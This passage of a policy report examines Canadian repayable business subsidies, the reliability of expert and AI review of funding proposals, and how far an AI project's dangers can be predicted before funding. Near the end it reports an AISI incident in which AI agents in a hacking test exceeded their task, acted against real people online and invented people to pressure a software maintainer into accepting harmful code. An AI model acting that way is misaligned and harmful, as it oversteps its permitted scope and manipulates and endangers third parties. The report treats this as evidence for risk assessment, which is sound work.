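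The published figures also leave out repayments by 88 of the roughly 210 companies in the 2017–18 table. Agreements signed before August 2006 keep repayment details confidential, and these companies had not let ISED publish theirs. They include IBM Canada, Mitel and Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, and they received about $555 million in total. Their repayments are counted in the $1.54 billion total. Subtracting every published repayment from that total leaves about $250 million, so the 88 companies together repaid at most about 45 percent of what they received, compared with 52 percent for the companies that disclosed. The gap is too small to show that companies with poor repayment records were the ones that withheld their figures.

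### What 49 cents on the dollar is worth

Repayment rates give the same weight to a dollar repaid in 2017 as to a dollar paid out in 1997. Suppose the government pays a company $100 and gets back $49 in equal yearly instalments of $3.06 from year 5 to year 20. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the first instalment is worth $2.40 on the day the government pays the company, the last is worth $1.15, and all 16 together are worth about $27. The subsidy is therefore about $73, although a reader of the table would assume $51. At the 4 percent rate used for the earlier loan example, the instalments are worth $30.50.

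Bombardier had repaid a third more than it received, but by the same arithmetic, the government earned about 2.9 percent a year if the average dollar took ten years to come back. That is less than the 4 percent it would pay to borrow in the earlier example, even before counting losses on the companies that failed.

Discounting also makes the officials' original forecast look less favorable. Technology Partnerships Canada's *Moving Forward* (1999) forecast repayments of $1.74 for every dollar invested if every project succeeded as fully as the companies projected. If those repayments were spread evenly over years 5 to 20 and discounted at 5 percent, they would be worth 97 cents. Even in this best case, the program would have fallen slightly short of breaking even.

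Trade rules can also treat repayable money as a subsidy. In 1999 the World Trade Organization ruled against Technology Partnerships Canada's support for regional aircraft, and officials had to shut the program down and restructure it, according to the program's *Investing In Our Future* (2000).

### Why one program recovers more than another

Repayment rates depend a lot on contract terms. In the Defence Industry Productivity Program, officials made some contributions unconditionally repayable and many more conditionally repayable. By October 1997, according to figures Robinson obtained, companies had repaid 44 percent of the unconditional money and 4 percent of the conditional money. Officials may have offered unconditional terms mainly to safer companies, and those repayments probably fell due sooner. Still, the difference within this one program is so large that it would be a mistake to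 compare two programs' rates without reading their contracts.

Later contracts further weakened the link between repayment and project success. Marta Morgan of Industry Canada told MPs, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, that the Strategic Aerospace and Defence Initiative would collect a royalty on a company's gross business revenue, whereas its predecessor, Technology Partnerships Canada, had used product sales. Research Money's *Government rolls out new repayable fund to assist aerospace and defence sector* reports that the older program had already tried using gross revenue near its end, and that the new one limited the repayment period to 15 years. With a royalty on gross revenue, an established manufacturer whose funded project fails will still repay out of its other sales. The change protects taxpayers, but a higher repayment rate under the new rules would not show that officials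 had become better at choosing projects.

Some "repayments" have little to do with sales. Of the first $16.1 million that Technology Partnerships Canada collected, only $2.7 million was royalties. Another $9.3 million came from warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. The government sold warrants at a profit when share prices rose during the technology boom that ended in 2000. The remaining $4.1 million was recovered from companies, nearly all of it in settlements with two whose agreements had ended early. Officials calculated a return of more than 26 percent a year on the program's contributions to those two companies, which makes them some of its best investments by this measure.

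A company's survival matters too, but a funded company can be sold. The 2009 table lists a 2004 agreement with Xantrex Technology. By 2017–18, an agreement with the same date and the same maximum contribution belonged to Schneider Electric, a French company, which had repaid $7.6 million on $5.7 million. The repayment figure would be the same if Schneider had moved all of Xantrex's research to France, though Canadians might then have lost most of the benefit that justified the contribution.

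Officials who wanted a high repayment rate would choose large, profitable companies with products close to market. Those companies are also the most likely to carry out their projects without public money. An official who is good at finding projects that need public money may therefore have a lower repayment rate than one who is not.

### The critics and the defense

Robinson argues more broadly that officials should not choose companies at all. He says a bad choice can ruin private investors, while officials face no comparable discipline and ministers care mainly about announcing jobs. He adds that unfunded companies pay taxes that support their rivals, and that some entrepreneurs become better at lobbying than at business. He wanted the government to close the program and cut taxes instead.

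Some of Robinson's evidence bears on officials' judgment more directly than the repayment rate does. In 2000–01, the program authorized 85 percent of the year's money in March, the last month of the fiscal year. The best proposals were unlikely to all be ready in the same month, and officials hurrying to spend a budget have less time to turn anyone down. Robinson also found that ministers had announced three contributions before officials authorized them, to Bombardier, CAE and Ballard Power Systems, a fuel cell company. But by 2017–18, these companies had repaid 68 percent of what they received under all their agreements with the program, a higher share than average. Ministers may have announced early because the companies looked safe, so the higher repayment doesn't show that skipping steps is harmless.

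The Fraser Institute's claim that Industry Canada "loses" $5 billion counts every dollar that companies had not repaid by 2012 as lost, but Technology Partnerships Canada alone collected about $750 million more over the next five years or so. The institute's point about interest is stronger. The department had received only $9 million in interest on $7.4 billion of repayable contributions in three decades, so the public bore nearly all the cost of waiting for repayment.

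The government replied that these were investments, not loans. In 2002 a minister told the House of Commons, in an answer recorded on openparliament.ca, that they were meant to help companies develop technology that would bring jobs and prosperity. Technology Partnerships Canada said in 2006 that the program's policy benefits went far beyond financial returns. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a public fund to behave like a bank, but it means the government had to show those benefits, and the department was slow to do so. It had promised a final evaluation of the program's effectiveness for 2011, then postponed it to 2015–16.

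Officials gave one figure for the benefits, the private investment their money attracted, which they called leverage. In 1999 they forecast that, if all the projects succeeded, $775 million in contributions would attract about $4 billion, or $5.17 for every public dollar. A year later they lowered the forecast to $4.26.

About half of the $5.17 follows from the cost-sharing rule. The program paid on average 27.9 percent of a project's supported costs, so the companies paid the other 72.1 percent, or $2.58 for each public dollar. Officials reported $2.59 as "leveraged" company spending. If the program had paid only 10 percent, that figure would have been $9, whether or not the funding changed what any company did.

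The other half is costs the program did not support, such as land and buildings, and later investment in production. Some of the companies' money was also public. The program's annual reports list federal research tax credits and other federal and provincial assistance among the ways companies paid their share. If tax credits covered a fifth of a company's $72 on a $100 project, the public would pay about $42 and the company $58, and actual private spending per public dollar would fall from $2.58 to $1.36.

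Like the Strategic Innovation Fund's 20-to-1 ratio, these figures also include whatever the companies would have spent anyway. If officials contributed $15 million to the tumor-detection company's $50 million project, they could report leverage of $2.33 per dollar as soon as the company signed. But if the company would have spent $25 million without help, the contribution attracted only $10 million, or 67 cents per dollar.

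### Forecasts as a test of judgment

A repayment rate is more informative when we can compare it with an earlier forecast, because the comparison can show whether officials understood what they were funding. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #79 for Public Accounts in the 41st Parliament*, a record of a 2013 hearing, Conservative MP John Williamson said a minister had first forecast that Technology Partnerships Canada would recover $1.50 to $2 per dollar, and a later minister, David Emerson, had lowered this to 80 cents. Williamson said internal records from 2004–05 put the expected total at about 21 percent.

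The Fraser Institute reports that consultants told the department in 2005 that it had cut its estimates of total repayments by 55 percent since signing the contracts. A 55 percent cut to the 1999 forecast of $1.74 leaves about 78 cents, close to Emerson's figure. The cut also makes the department's regular statement that repayments were "in line with forecasts" less reassuring, since officials could make it true by lowering the forecasts.

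The first forecasts were too high because officials took the companies' own sales projections and assumed that every project would succeed. The emissions estimates were too high for much the same reason. But the 21 percent forecast, if Williamson described it correctly, was much too low, and companies had passed it by 2012. Given such large errors in both directions, officials do not seem to have had a good idea of what their portfolio was worth, even eight years after they started.

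Early success rates were no better as a measure of officials' judgment. In its 2000 report, the program said that fewer than 1 percent of its projects did not succeed, but the next paragraph listed five failures among 116 investments, or about 4 percent. Only 26 projects had finished their research by then, so most of the others had not yet had a chance to fail in the market.

Auditors could have compared forecasts with results, but they didn't. When Williamson asked whether the auditors had checked the department's repayment forecasts in their 2012 audit, Glenn Wheeler of the Auditor General's office answered, "No, we did not." The auditors had checked whether companies paid on time.

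### What repayment terms reveal about an AI company

The Strategic Innovation Fund awarded $10.4 billion over six years and paid out $5.8 billion, some of it non-repayable, according to The Logic. Repayments on its AI projects will be close to zero for years, and critics will probably say that the officials chose badly. The low repayments will be no better evidence of that than the 2.58 percent figure was.

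Pratt & Whitney's slow start is also a poor guide to AI companies. Airlines fly an engine for decades, so a royalty on engine sales can keep growing long after the research ends, but an AI model may be out of date within a couple of years. If the tumor-detection company took four years to build its system and had a three-year grace period, its first repayment would come in year 8, when it would probably be selling something quite different. A royalty on that product alone could bring in almost nothing even if the project had succeeded. A royalty on all of the company's revenue would bring in more, but would mostly reflect how well its later products did.

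Before they sign, officials can learn something about a company's expectations from the repayment terms it will accept. Under the earlier conditional contribution of $10 million for 1 percent of revenue, a company that expects sales of $10 million a year would repay only $1.5 million over the 15 years, which is a very good deal. A company that expects $200 million a year would repay $30 million, and might find a bank loan cheaper. So the offer attracts companies that privately expect weak sales. Such companies have more reason to avoid a fixed repayment schedule. Officials could offer both and ask each applicant to explain its choice. They should interpret the answer carefully, since a young AI company may refuse a fixed schedule simply because it has no steady income yet.

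The choice would show what sales the company expects, but not whether its product is safe. A royalty could even make officials slightly less keen to find out whether it is. Technology Partnerships Canada was allowed to put repayments back into its own fund. An AI program with the same arrangement that collected 1 percent of $100 million in yearly sales of a tumor detector would lose $1 million a year for new projects if a health regulator withdrew the detector for missing cancers.

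## Can expert reviewers tell in advance which projects will succeed?

Canadian officials often relied on companies' own figures when they forecast emissions cuts and repayments, and many of those forecasts were wrong. Sustainable Development Technology Canada consulted independent experts on every proposal, but the emissions cuts expected from most of its completed projects still shrank after approval.

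Most research on expert review comes from science funding, where agencies have kept reviewers' scores for decades and researchers can count the papers and patents that followed. This research suggests that experts can recognize a weak proposal fairly well but struggle to choose between two strong ones. Choosing reviewers with more expertise does not seem to help much.

### How much reviewers disagree

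*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 43 reviewers scored a common set of 25 applications for US health research grants. The reviewers did not agree on which applications were good.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues published a much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, in September 2026. They collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and could use about two-thirds of the reviews. Reviewers scored applications from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent), and a typical score was 0.57 points away from the application's average. Most applications score close together, so half a point can move one past many of its rivals.

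A better measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The rest comes from other things, such as who reviewed them. At 1, a score would depend only on the application, and at 0 it would not depend on the application at all. Researchers often treat 0.75 as good.

| Funder | Average reviews per application | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average score | Reviewers needed to reach 0.75 |
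|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

Averaging more reviews raises reliability, but slowly. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). At the Research Council, r is 0.23, so the formula gives a reliability of about 0.50 for three or four reviewers and 0.77 for eleven.

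Few programs could have eleven people review each application. The Strategic Innovation Fund approved 55 applications in two years, which would have required 605 reviews. Outside experts at Sustainable Development Technology Canada spent roughly 18 hours each on a proposal. At that pace, the reviews would take almost 11,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

The Foundation Dam's reviewers differed by the fewest points of any funder's, yet its scores were the least reliable. Its applications all received similar scores, so small disagreements were enough to change their ranking. An AI program that attracted only good applicants would have the same problem.

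Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers with specialist knowledge of an application's subject disagreed about 15 percent more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Specialists may notice unsettled questions that a generalist would miss, or they may get the hardest applications. For the tumor detector, a radiologist might doubt that hospitals will use it while a machine learning researcher thinks the training data are too narrow, and both could be right. A funder therefore can't expect specialists to agree, though their greater disagreement doesn't prove that they judged worse.

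Reviewers who spent more effort on an application disagreed about 6 percent less. Training reviewers to be less harsh or less generous would achieve little, because correcting every reviewer's usual strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, however, found high agreement between reviewers in a European Union program, even in their independent scores. The paper suggests that strong applications and fierce competition may partly explain this. The evaluation procedures and statistics also differ from those in other studies, so it is hard to say whether the EU's reviewers were really better.

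### Do scores predict results?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so researchers have also compared scores with what the funded projects produced. Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded over nearly 30 years. Grants with better scores led to more publications and citations, though scores explained only some of the variation.

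Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 of those grants with scores in the best 20 percent. Within that group, the scores predicted productivity poorly. This is the range that matters to a funder that can support only one application in five or ten.

Both findings can be correct. Suppose that scores and results have a correlation of 0.30 across all applications, so that scores explain 9 percent of the variation in results. Scores vary much less among the top fifth of applications. If scores across all applications are normally distributed, the correlation within the top fifth falls to about 0.15, and scores explain only 2 percent of the variation. The correlation falls because these applications are more alike, even though the reviewers are equally skilled in both cases.

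Neither study can show whether reviewers rejected the right applications, because both cover only grants that the NIH funded. Citations are an imperfect measure of success in science and a poor one for a company that wants to sell software to hospitals. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance."

### Small-business grants at the US Energy Department

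The US Small Business Innovation Research program pays small firms to develop new technology, so it resembles Canadian industrial funding more than health research does. Howell (2019) studied the Energy Department's part of the program, using applications and officials' rankings from 1995 to 2013 in two offices, one for energy efficiency and renewable energy and one for fossil energy.

Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those at the top. If a competition had money for three firms, the third and fourth were probably about equally good, but only the third got a grant. Howell compared many such pairs to estimate the effect of the grant itself.

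Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patenting and revenue. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reported that an award raised the chance of venture capital from 10 to 19 percent.

This result does not show that the officials chose well. If they had ranked the firms at random, the funded firms would still have done better, as long as the money helped. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that the rankings closely matched the officials' award decisions, but that shows only that officials followed their own rankings. To test the rankings, one would have to check whether higher-ranked firms usually did better than lower-ranked ones when both had grants or when neither did.

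Howell concluded that the award's benefit probably did not come from signaling a firm's quality to investors. Santoleri et al. (2022) tested this more directly in a European Union program for small firms, where some applicants received a "quality stamp" but no money. Firms that received money did better than similar firms that did not, while the stamp alone did not improve performance. Investors may have learned little from the reviewers' approval, or the firms may have needed money more than recognition.

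A program can therefore do a lot of good even if its officials can't tell which of two decent firms will succeed. *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) summarizes reviews of these grants at five US agencies. It was written by people who took part in the reviews, and it concludes that the programs work, though differently in each agency.

The grants Howell studied also had stronger effects on firms that were short of money. Officials can tell from a firm's accounts whether it is short of money, which is much easier than judging whether its product will sell. They may therefore use their time better by assessing which firms need the money than by predicting which will succeed.

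### Program directors who overrule reviewers

ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research, lets technical experts on its staff overrule outside reviewers. These program directors serve renewable three-year terms. Each one designs a program, collects outside reviews of the proposals, and recommends which to fund. ARPA-E's head nearly always follows the recommendation.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and directors selected 31 percent. To see how far directors departed from the scores, the study identified the proposals that would have won if the agency had funded those with the highest average scores. In a battery program with 74 proposals and nine awards, for example, it counted any funded proposal outside the top nine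 as "promoted."

By this measure, directors had promoted 55 percent of the 165 projects completed by the end of 2015. If they had ignored the scores entirely, the figure would have been about 69 percent, so their choices were closer to ignoring the ranking than to following it. An extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points.

Critics of peer review have long complained that averaging scores eliminates unusual ideas. At ARPA-E, when two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to pick the one that reviewers disagreed about. They liked proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer and were not put off by a hostile one. They also seemed to favor proposals that reviewers called "creative." Reviewers who called a proposal "risky" gave it higher scores on average, so they did not treat risk as a fault.

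The promoted projects did as well as the others on the available measures, which were publications, patent applications, and signs of commercial progress such as private investment. Three-quarters of all projects had produced at least one of these, and 8 percent had produced all three.

The directors may have known things that made up for the lower scores, or the scores may not have predicted much, so that any sensible choice among these proposals would have done equally well. ARPA-E had already used short concept papers to decide which applicants to encourage to submit full proposals, which probably removed many of the weakest ideas. The data can't separate the two explanations, and with 165 projects, chance could hide a gap of up to about 13 percentage points in the share that produced something. The outcomes are also early. Kearney is an investor at a firm that supports some companies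 funded by ARPA-E, so he may have an interest in the result, but the finding that selection departed from the scores doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the projects.

### How well do experts judge AI safety proposals?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship program, asked experts to compare proposals for AI safety research. They wanted to build a test for AI models, but they also learned a lot about human reviewers.

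An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in response to questions based on real ones. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements and could change their scores.

Before discussion, researchers who compared the same two proposals preferred the same one 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to classify the causes of disagreement. In 23 percent of cases, researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21 percent, they disagreed about how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. In 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know about relevant earlier work.

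Discussion helped when researchers were sure of their views. When a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, the two researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed 68 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which one confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. For the remaining 92 pairs of proposals, they estimate that other experts would agree with the label 77 percent of the time.

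The 77 percent figure therefore applies to the clearest cases, after discussion and filtering. An official has to decide on every application, including those where the experts would be closer to 53 percent. But Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so they may be more alike than real ones and harder to tell apart.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, about six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. More time would probably have prevented some of the misreadings, but it would not have settled whether an untested technique will work.

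An expert's label shows which proposal an experienced researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so the labels can't show which would have succeeded or made AI safer. If most safety researchers shared a mistaken belief about how future AI systems will behave, they could all agree and be wrong. Labels are more useful as a check on consistency. A funder that gets opposite answers from two experts on the same proposal knows it shouldn't put much weight on either.

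### AI models as reviewers

If good reviewers are scarce, a funder might use an AI model for some of the reviewing. TASTE measures how often a model picks the same proposal from a pair as an expert does, so guessing would score 50 percent. Of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, the best, Claude Fable 5, matched the expert in 60 percent of the pairs, and the worst in about 41 percent.

Even the 60 percent may be partly luck. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would typically score within about five points of 50 percent, and the best of 19 such models would score nearly 60 on average. Fable 5 improved from 48 percent to 60 percent when it had more time to reason, which suggests some real ability. But it was the only model that improved with extra reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

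Some of the models' mistakes would matter a lot in a real competition. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite being instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Applicants could exploit this bias by repeating the wording of a funding notice.

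Applicants will use AI too. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), researchers gave six language models the scientific literature as of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with what scientists in the same four fields published in 2026. The models' proposals covered the fields' topics and methods but rarely included the specific approaches scientists went on to use. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing who had written it rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success.

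The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since a published paper has already passed a test that a proposal has not. Still, it is a warning for officials. A clear, well-organized application used to be some evidence that a company had thought its project through, but it is weaker evidence now that a model can write one in minutes.

Until someone tests AI reviewers on real grant competitions, their safest use is probably checking facts. Misreadings and ignorance of earlier work caused about a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE, and using a model to find such errors would help reviewers without choosing projects for them.

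### Rejecting weak proposals and ranking strong ones

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* provides the clearest evidence that reviewers are better at rejecting applications than at ranking them. It measured how often two reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. Pairs agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than pairs with less.

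Some of that gap would appear even without any skill. If two reviewers each pick one application in five at random, the second will on average agree with 80 percent of the first one's rejections and only 20 percent of the first one's choices, because both reject most applications. So the 81 percent is weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

TASTE avoids this problem because each comparison has only two options, so guessing always gives about 50 percent. Among confident judgments after discussion, agreement was 68 percent for pairs of proposals answering the same question, and 83 percent for the few of those pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. For the far more numerous pairs answering different questions, agreement rose from 64 to 79 percent with the same score gap. Experts recognize large differences in quality, but Fang and colleagues found that scores were of little use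 once only strong applications remained.

Funders may mostly need reviewers to reject weak proposals. Suppose officials receive 100 proposals. Sixty each have a 5 percent chance of success, and forty each have a 30 percent chance. If officials choose at random, 15 percent of the projects they fund will succeed on average. If they can identify and reject the weak sixty, the success rate doubles to 30 percent, even if they choose at random among the rest.

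All of this concerns delivery risk. None of these studies tested whether reviewers can spot a project that would work and harm people.

### Discretion, staged payments and lotteries

Researchers and funders have proposed several ways to choose projects when scores can't separate the strong ones.

One option is to let a knowledgeable official decide. ARPA-E's record suggests that this does no obvious harm to short-term results and lets an agency fund ideas that divide reviewers. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) counts the directors' autonomy among the features important to the agency's success. ARPA-E hires its directors for their technical knowledge, and they leave after a few years, so they have little reason to protect a long record of safe choices. When a director has a conflict of interest, another one handles the proposal. The directors of Canada's clean technology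 foundation also knew their industry, but they did not always handle their conflicts of interest properly. A career program officer with no background in AI would lack the ARPA-E directors' technical knowledge and short tenure, even if given the same freedom.

Another option is to pay in stages, giving many projects a little money and then more to those that do well. Howell's results are encouraging because the grants that doubled firms' chances of raising venture capital were early-stage awards. But Howell did not show that officials then chose the right firms for more money, or compare staged grants with a single large one. Staging also requires funders to stop some projects. At ARPA-E, the average completed project ran for 2.7 years instead of the originally agreed 2.2, and its award grew from US$2.14 million to US$2.38 million. The extra time may have been a sensible response to good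 results, but a funder that mostly extends projects gains little from paying in stages.

The third is a partial lottery. Fang and Casadevall argued for this in *Research Funding* because NIH reviewers could not predict which of the best applications would be most productive. Reviewers would first reject proposals without enough merit, and a draw would decide among the rest. The evidence is mostly indirect. If scores barely predict which of the top applications will do best, a draw would choose among them almost as well, and it would remove any advantage from lobbying or a friendly reviewer.

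A lottery would also help measure incrementality. UKRI compared funded companies with unsuccessful applicants, but some of the difference may have come from reviewers picking better projects. If 200 companies passed the screening for computing subsidies and a draw chose 100 of them, the two groups would be alike on average except for the subsidy. After three years, the government could compare their sales, staff and products to find out what the subsidy had achieved.

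A draw suits programs with many small, similar applications, such as the AI Compute Access Fund. It doesn't suit a $700 million battery plant, where there may be only one applicant and ministers have to answer for the choice. Losing companies might also find it hard to accept that their applications were as good as the winners'. And a draw would be unsafe if the screening removed only projects that were unlikely to work, because a dangerous project can be likely to work.

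## Can the danger of an AI project be judged before the system exists?

Officials can leave the choice among strong proposals to a lottery, or to one experienced colleague, only if they have first removed the dangerous ones. How much harm a project could do depends on what the system can do, who gets hold of it and how they use it. But when a company applies for development money, there is usually no system to test, so officials have to judge the risk from a plan, a team and a budget.

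Some AI projects have something to test before they are funded, such as the working prototypes that FedNor requires. A company that plans to adapt someone else's model can name it, so officials could have that model tested before they pay.

David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in England, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they see the harms, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

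Collingridge's dilemma fits public funding closely, because officials have the most power over a project just before they sign the agreement, when they also know least about the system. One sentence in a draft agreement could require the tumor-detection company to test its system on scans from four kinds of hospital. If 50 hospitals have already bought a detector that works badly in some of them, the company has to collect new scans, retrain the system and probably go back to the health regulator.

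### What a proposal reveals

Officials do know some things before they sign:

| Item in the proposal | What it helps predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Rough overall ability of a model that the company trains from scratch | Ability of a model that the company adapts from an existing one |
| Training data | Subjects the model will know well, and groups of people it may serve badly | What others teach the model later |
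| Intended abilities | Who will use the system, and who suffers if it fails | Abilities that nobody asked for |
| Degree of autonomy | Whether a person can stop a mistake before it does harm | Whether that person will really check |
| Release plan | Whether the company can fix, monitor or withdraw the system | Whether the company will keep to the plan |
| Security | How easily an outsider could steal the model or tamper with it | New methods of attack |
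| The team's record | Whether the team tests its products and admits faults | How a new company will behave |

The computing budget is the easiest item to compare, and some governments use the amount of computing that went into training to decide which models need extra risk management. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, warn that this measure may be becoming less reliable. Developers now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, found that the measured ability of AI agents changed when it let them use more computing during a test.

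The data plan is a better guide to particular dangers, since a model learns little about a subject that is missing from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without biology texts that could help with weapons as well as medicine. The models kept their general abilities but knew little about the dangerous topics, even after 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33 percent relative to a baseline of random guessing, while useful abilities survived. An official can't inspect a training set, but can ask what the company will leave out of it and how it will check. Companies often keep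 such details secret for commercial reasons, but a funder is in a better position than most outsiders to insist on getting them.

An AI project's intended use can be misleading about its danger. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3, an early general-purpose language model, for fantasy role-playing, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic. A funding application for the game would have accurately described a harmless product.

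Autonomy and release matter because they affect whether people can catch and correct a mistake. If the tumor detector only flags scans, a radiologist can overrule it. If it also books biopsies by itself, nobody may notice an error until the patient arrives. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it, but it cannot recall a model after publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the safeguards.

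### What scaling laws predict

A company that trains a model from scratch can forecast some of the result. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, its data and its computing together. They call the formulas that describe this scaling laws. A simple version is

loss = e + A / C^a

where C is the computing used in training, e is the error that no amount of computing removes, and A and a are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. If a is 0.15, ten times the computing removes about 29 percent of the avoidable error, and a hundred times removes half. According to Bengio and colleagues, the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, a range of about a million to one.

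But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an official worried about danger needs to know about particular abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written partly for funders, explains the difference by comparing a model's overall performance to a season and a single ability to one day's weather. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect such a large improvement.

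Researchers still argue about how sudden such jumps are. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that the jumps may come from how researchers score the tasks. If a task has ten steps and counts as solved only when all ten are right, gradual improvement at each step can produce a sharp rise in the score. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time solves about 3 percent of the tasks. At 90 percent per step it solves about 35 percent, and at 99 percent it solves about 90 percent.

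This objection is more useful to a specialist than to an official. A tester who measures single steps may see a dangerous ability coming, but only after thinking of that ability and finding a way to measure it. Harm also usually depends on the whole task, since an incomplete cyberattack is no use to an attacker. And some abilities appear without any change in the model. Bengio and colleagues note that models became much better at adding large numbers when told to work step by step.

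Evidence from 2026 suggests that a planned model's abilities can be partly predicted from its training budget. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of language models to estimate, for each training budget, the score that 98 percent of models should fall below on each of six tests. Among models that came out later, the share below this ceiling stayed within two percentage points of 98 on four of the tests, but later models kept beating it on hard mathematics. This is fairly good news for funders, but the ceiling gives only a likely maximum, and models with similar budgets often scored very differently below it. The checks also covered only budgets that earlier developers had already tried, so they show little about a model larger than any before it.

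Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Small-Scale Experiments*, citing an earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks improve reliably with scale. In their own experiments, small models were very sensitive to their training settings. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, small errors grew when they extrapolated to larger models. A specialist who reads an applicant's results from a small pilot should therefore ask how many combinations of settings the applicant tried.

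Forecasters of the field as a whole have mostly underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several tests on which models scored far higher than experts had predicted. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2 to 25 percent within months of the test's release in November 2024. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that, if the trend held, AI systems would complete software projects lasting days with an 80 percent success rate by the end of the decade. By December the best models were often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, though perhaps not at that success rate.

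Scaling laws are no better at predicting benefit than danger. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4.5 model even though it had improved about as much as the laws implied, which suggests that the gains were not worth the price to customers.

### A finished model can still surprise its testers

Even with a finished system, testers can be wrong about what it will do. In July 2026, in a routine test of hacking skills, AISI set AI agents a security puzzle on a simulated network and ran the test 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs went beyond the puzzle and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

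The incident is weak evidence about how often such behavior happens in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a setup error made the puzzle look impossible to solve by permitted means. One model took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted. AISI also can't be sure to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

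The AISI case is stronger evidence about prediction. AISI employs specialists and could run the finished models as often as it liked, yet it wrote that the behavior was of a severity "we did not anticipate". It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A funding program faces the same problem over a longer period, because its officials may approve a project under one generation of AI and still be paying claims two generations later.

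How much danger an official can foresee depends on the kind of system, as three invented proposals show.

### A hospital scheduling tool

Suppose a hospital asks a regional agency for $400,000 to build software that predicts which patients will miss appointments, so that clerks can double-book those slots.

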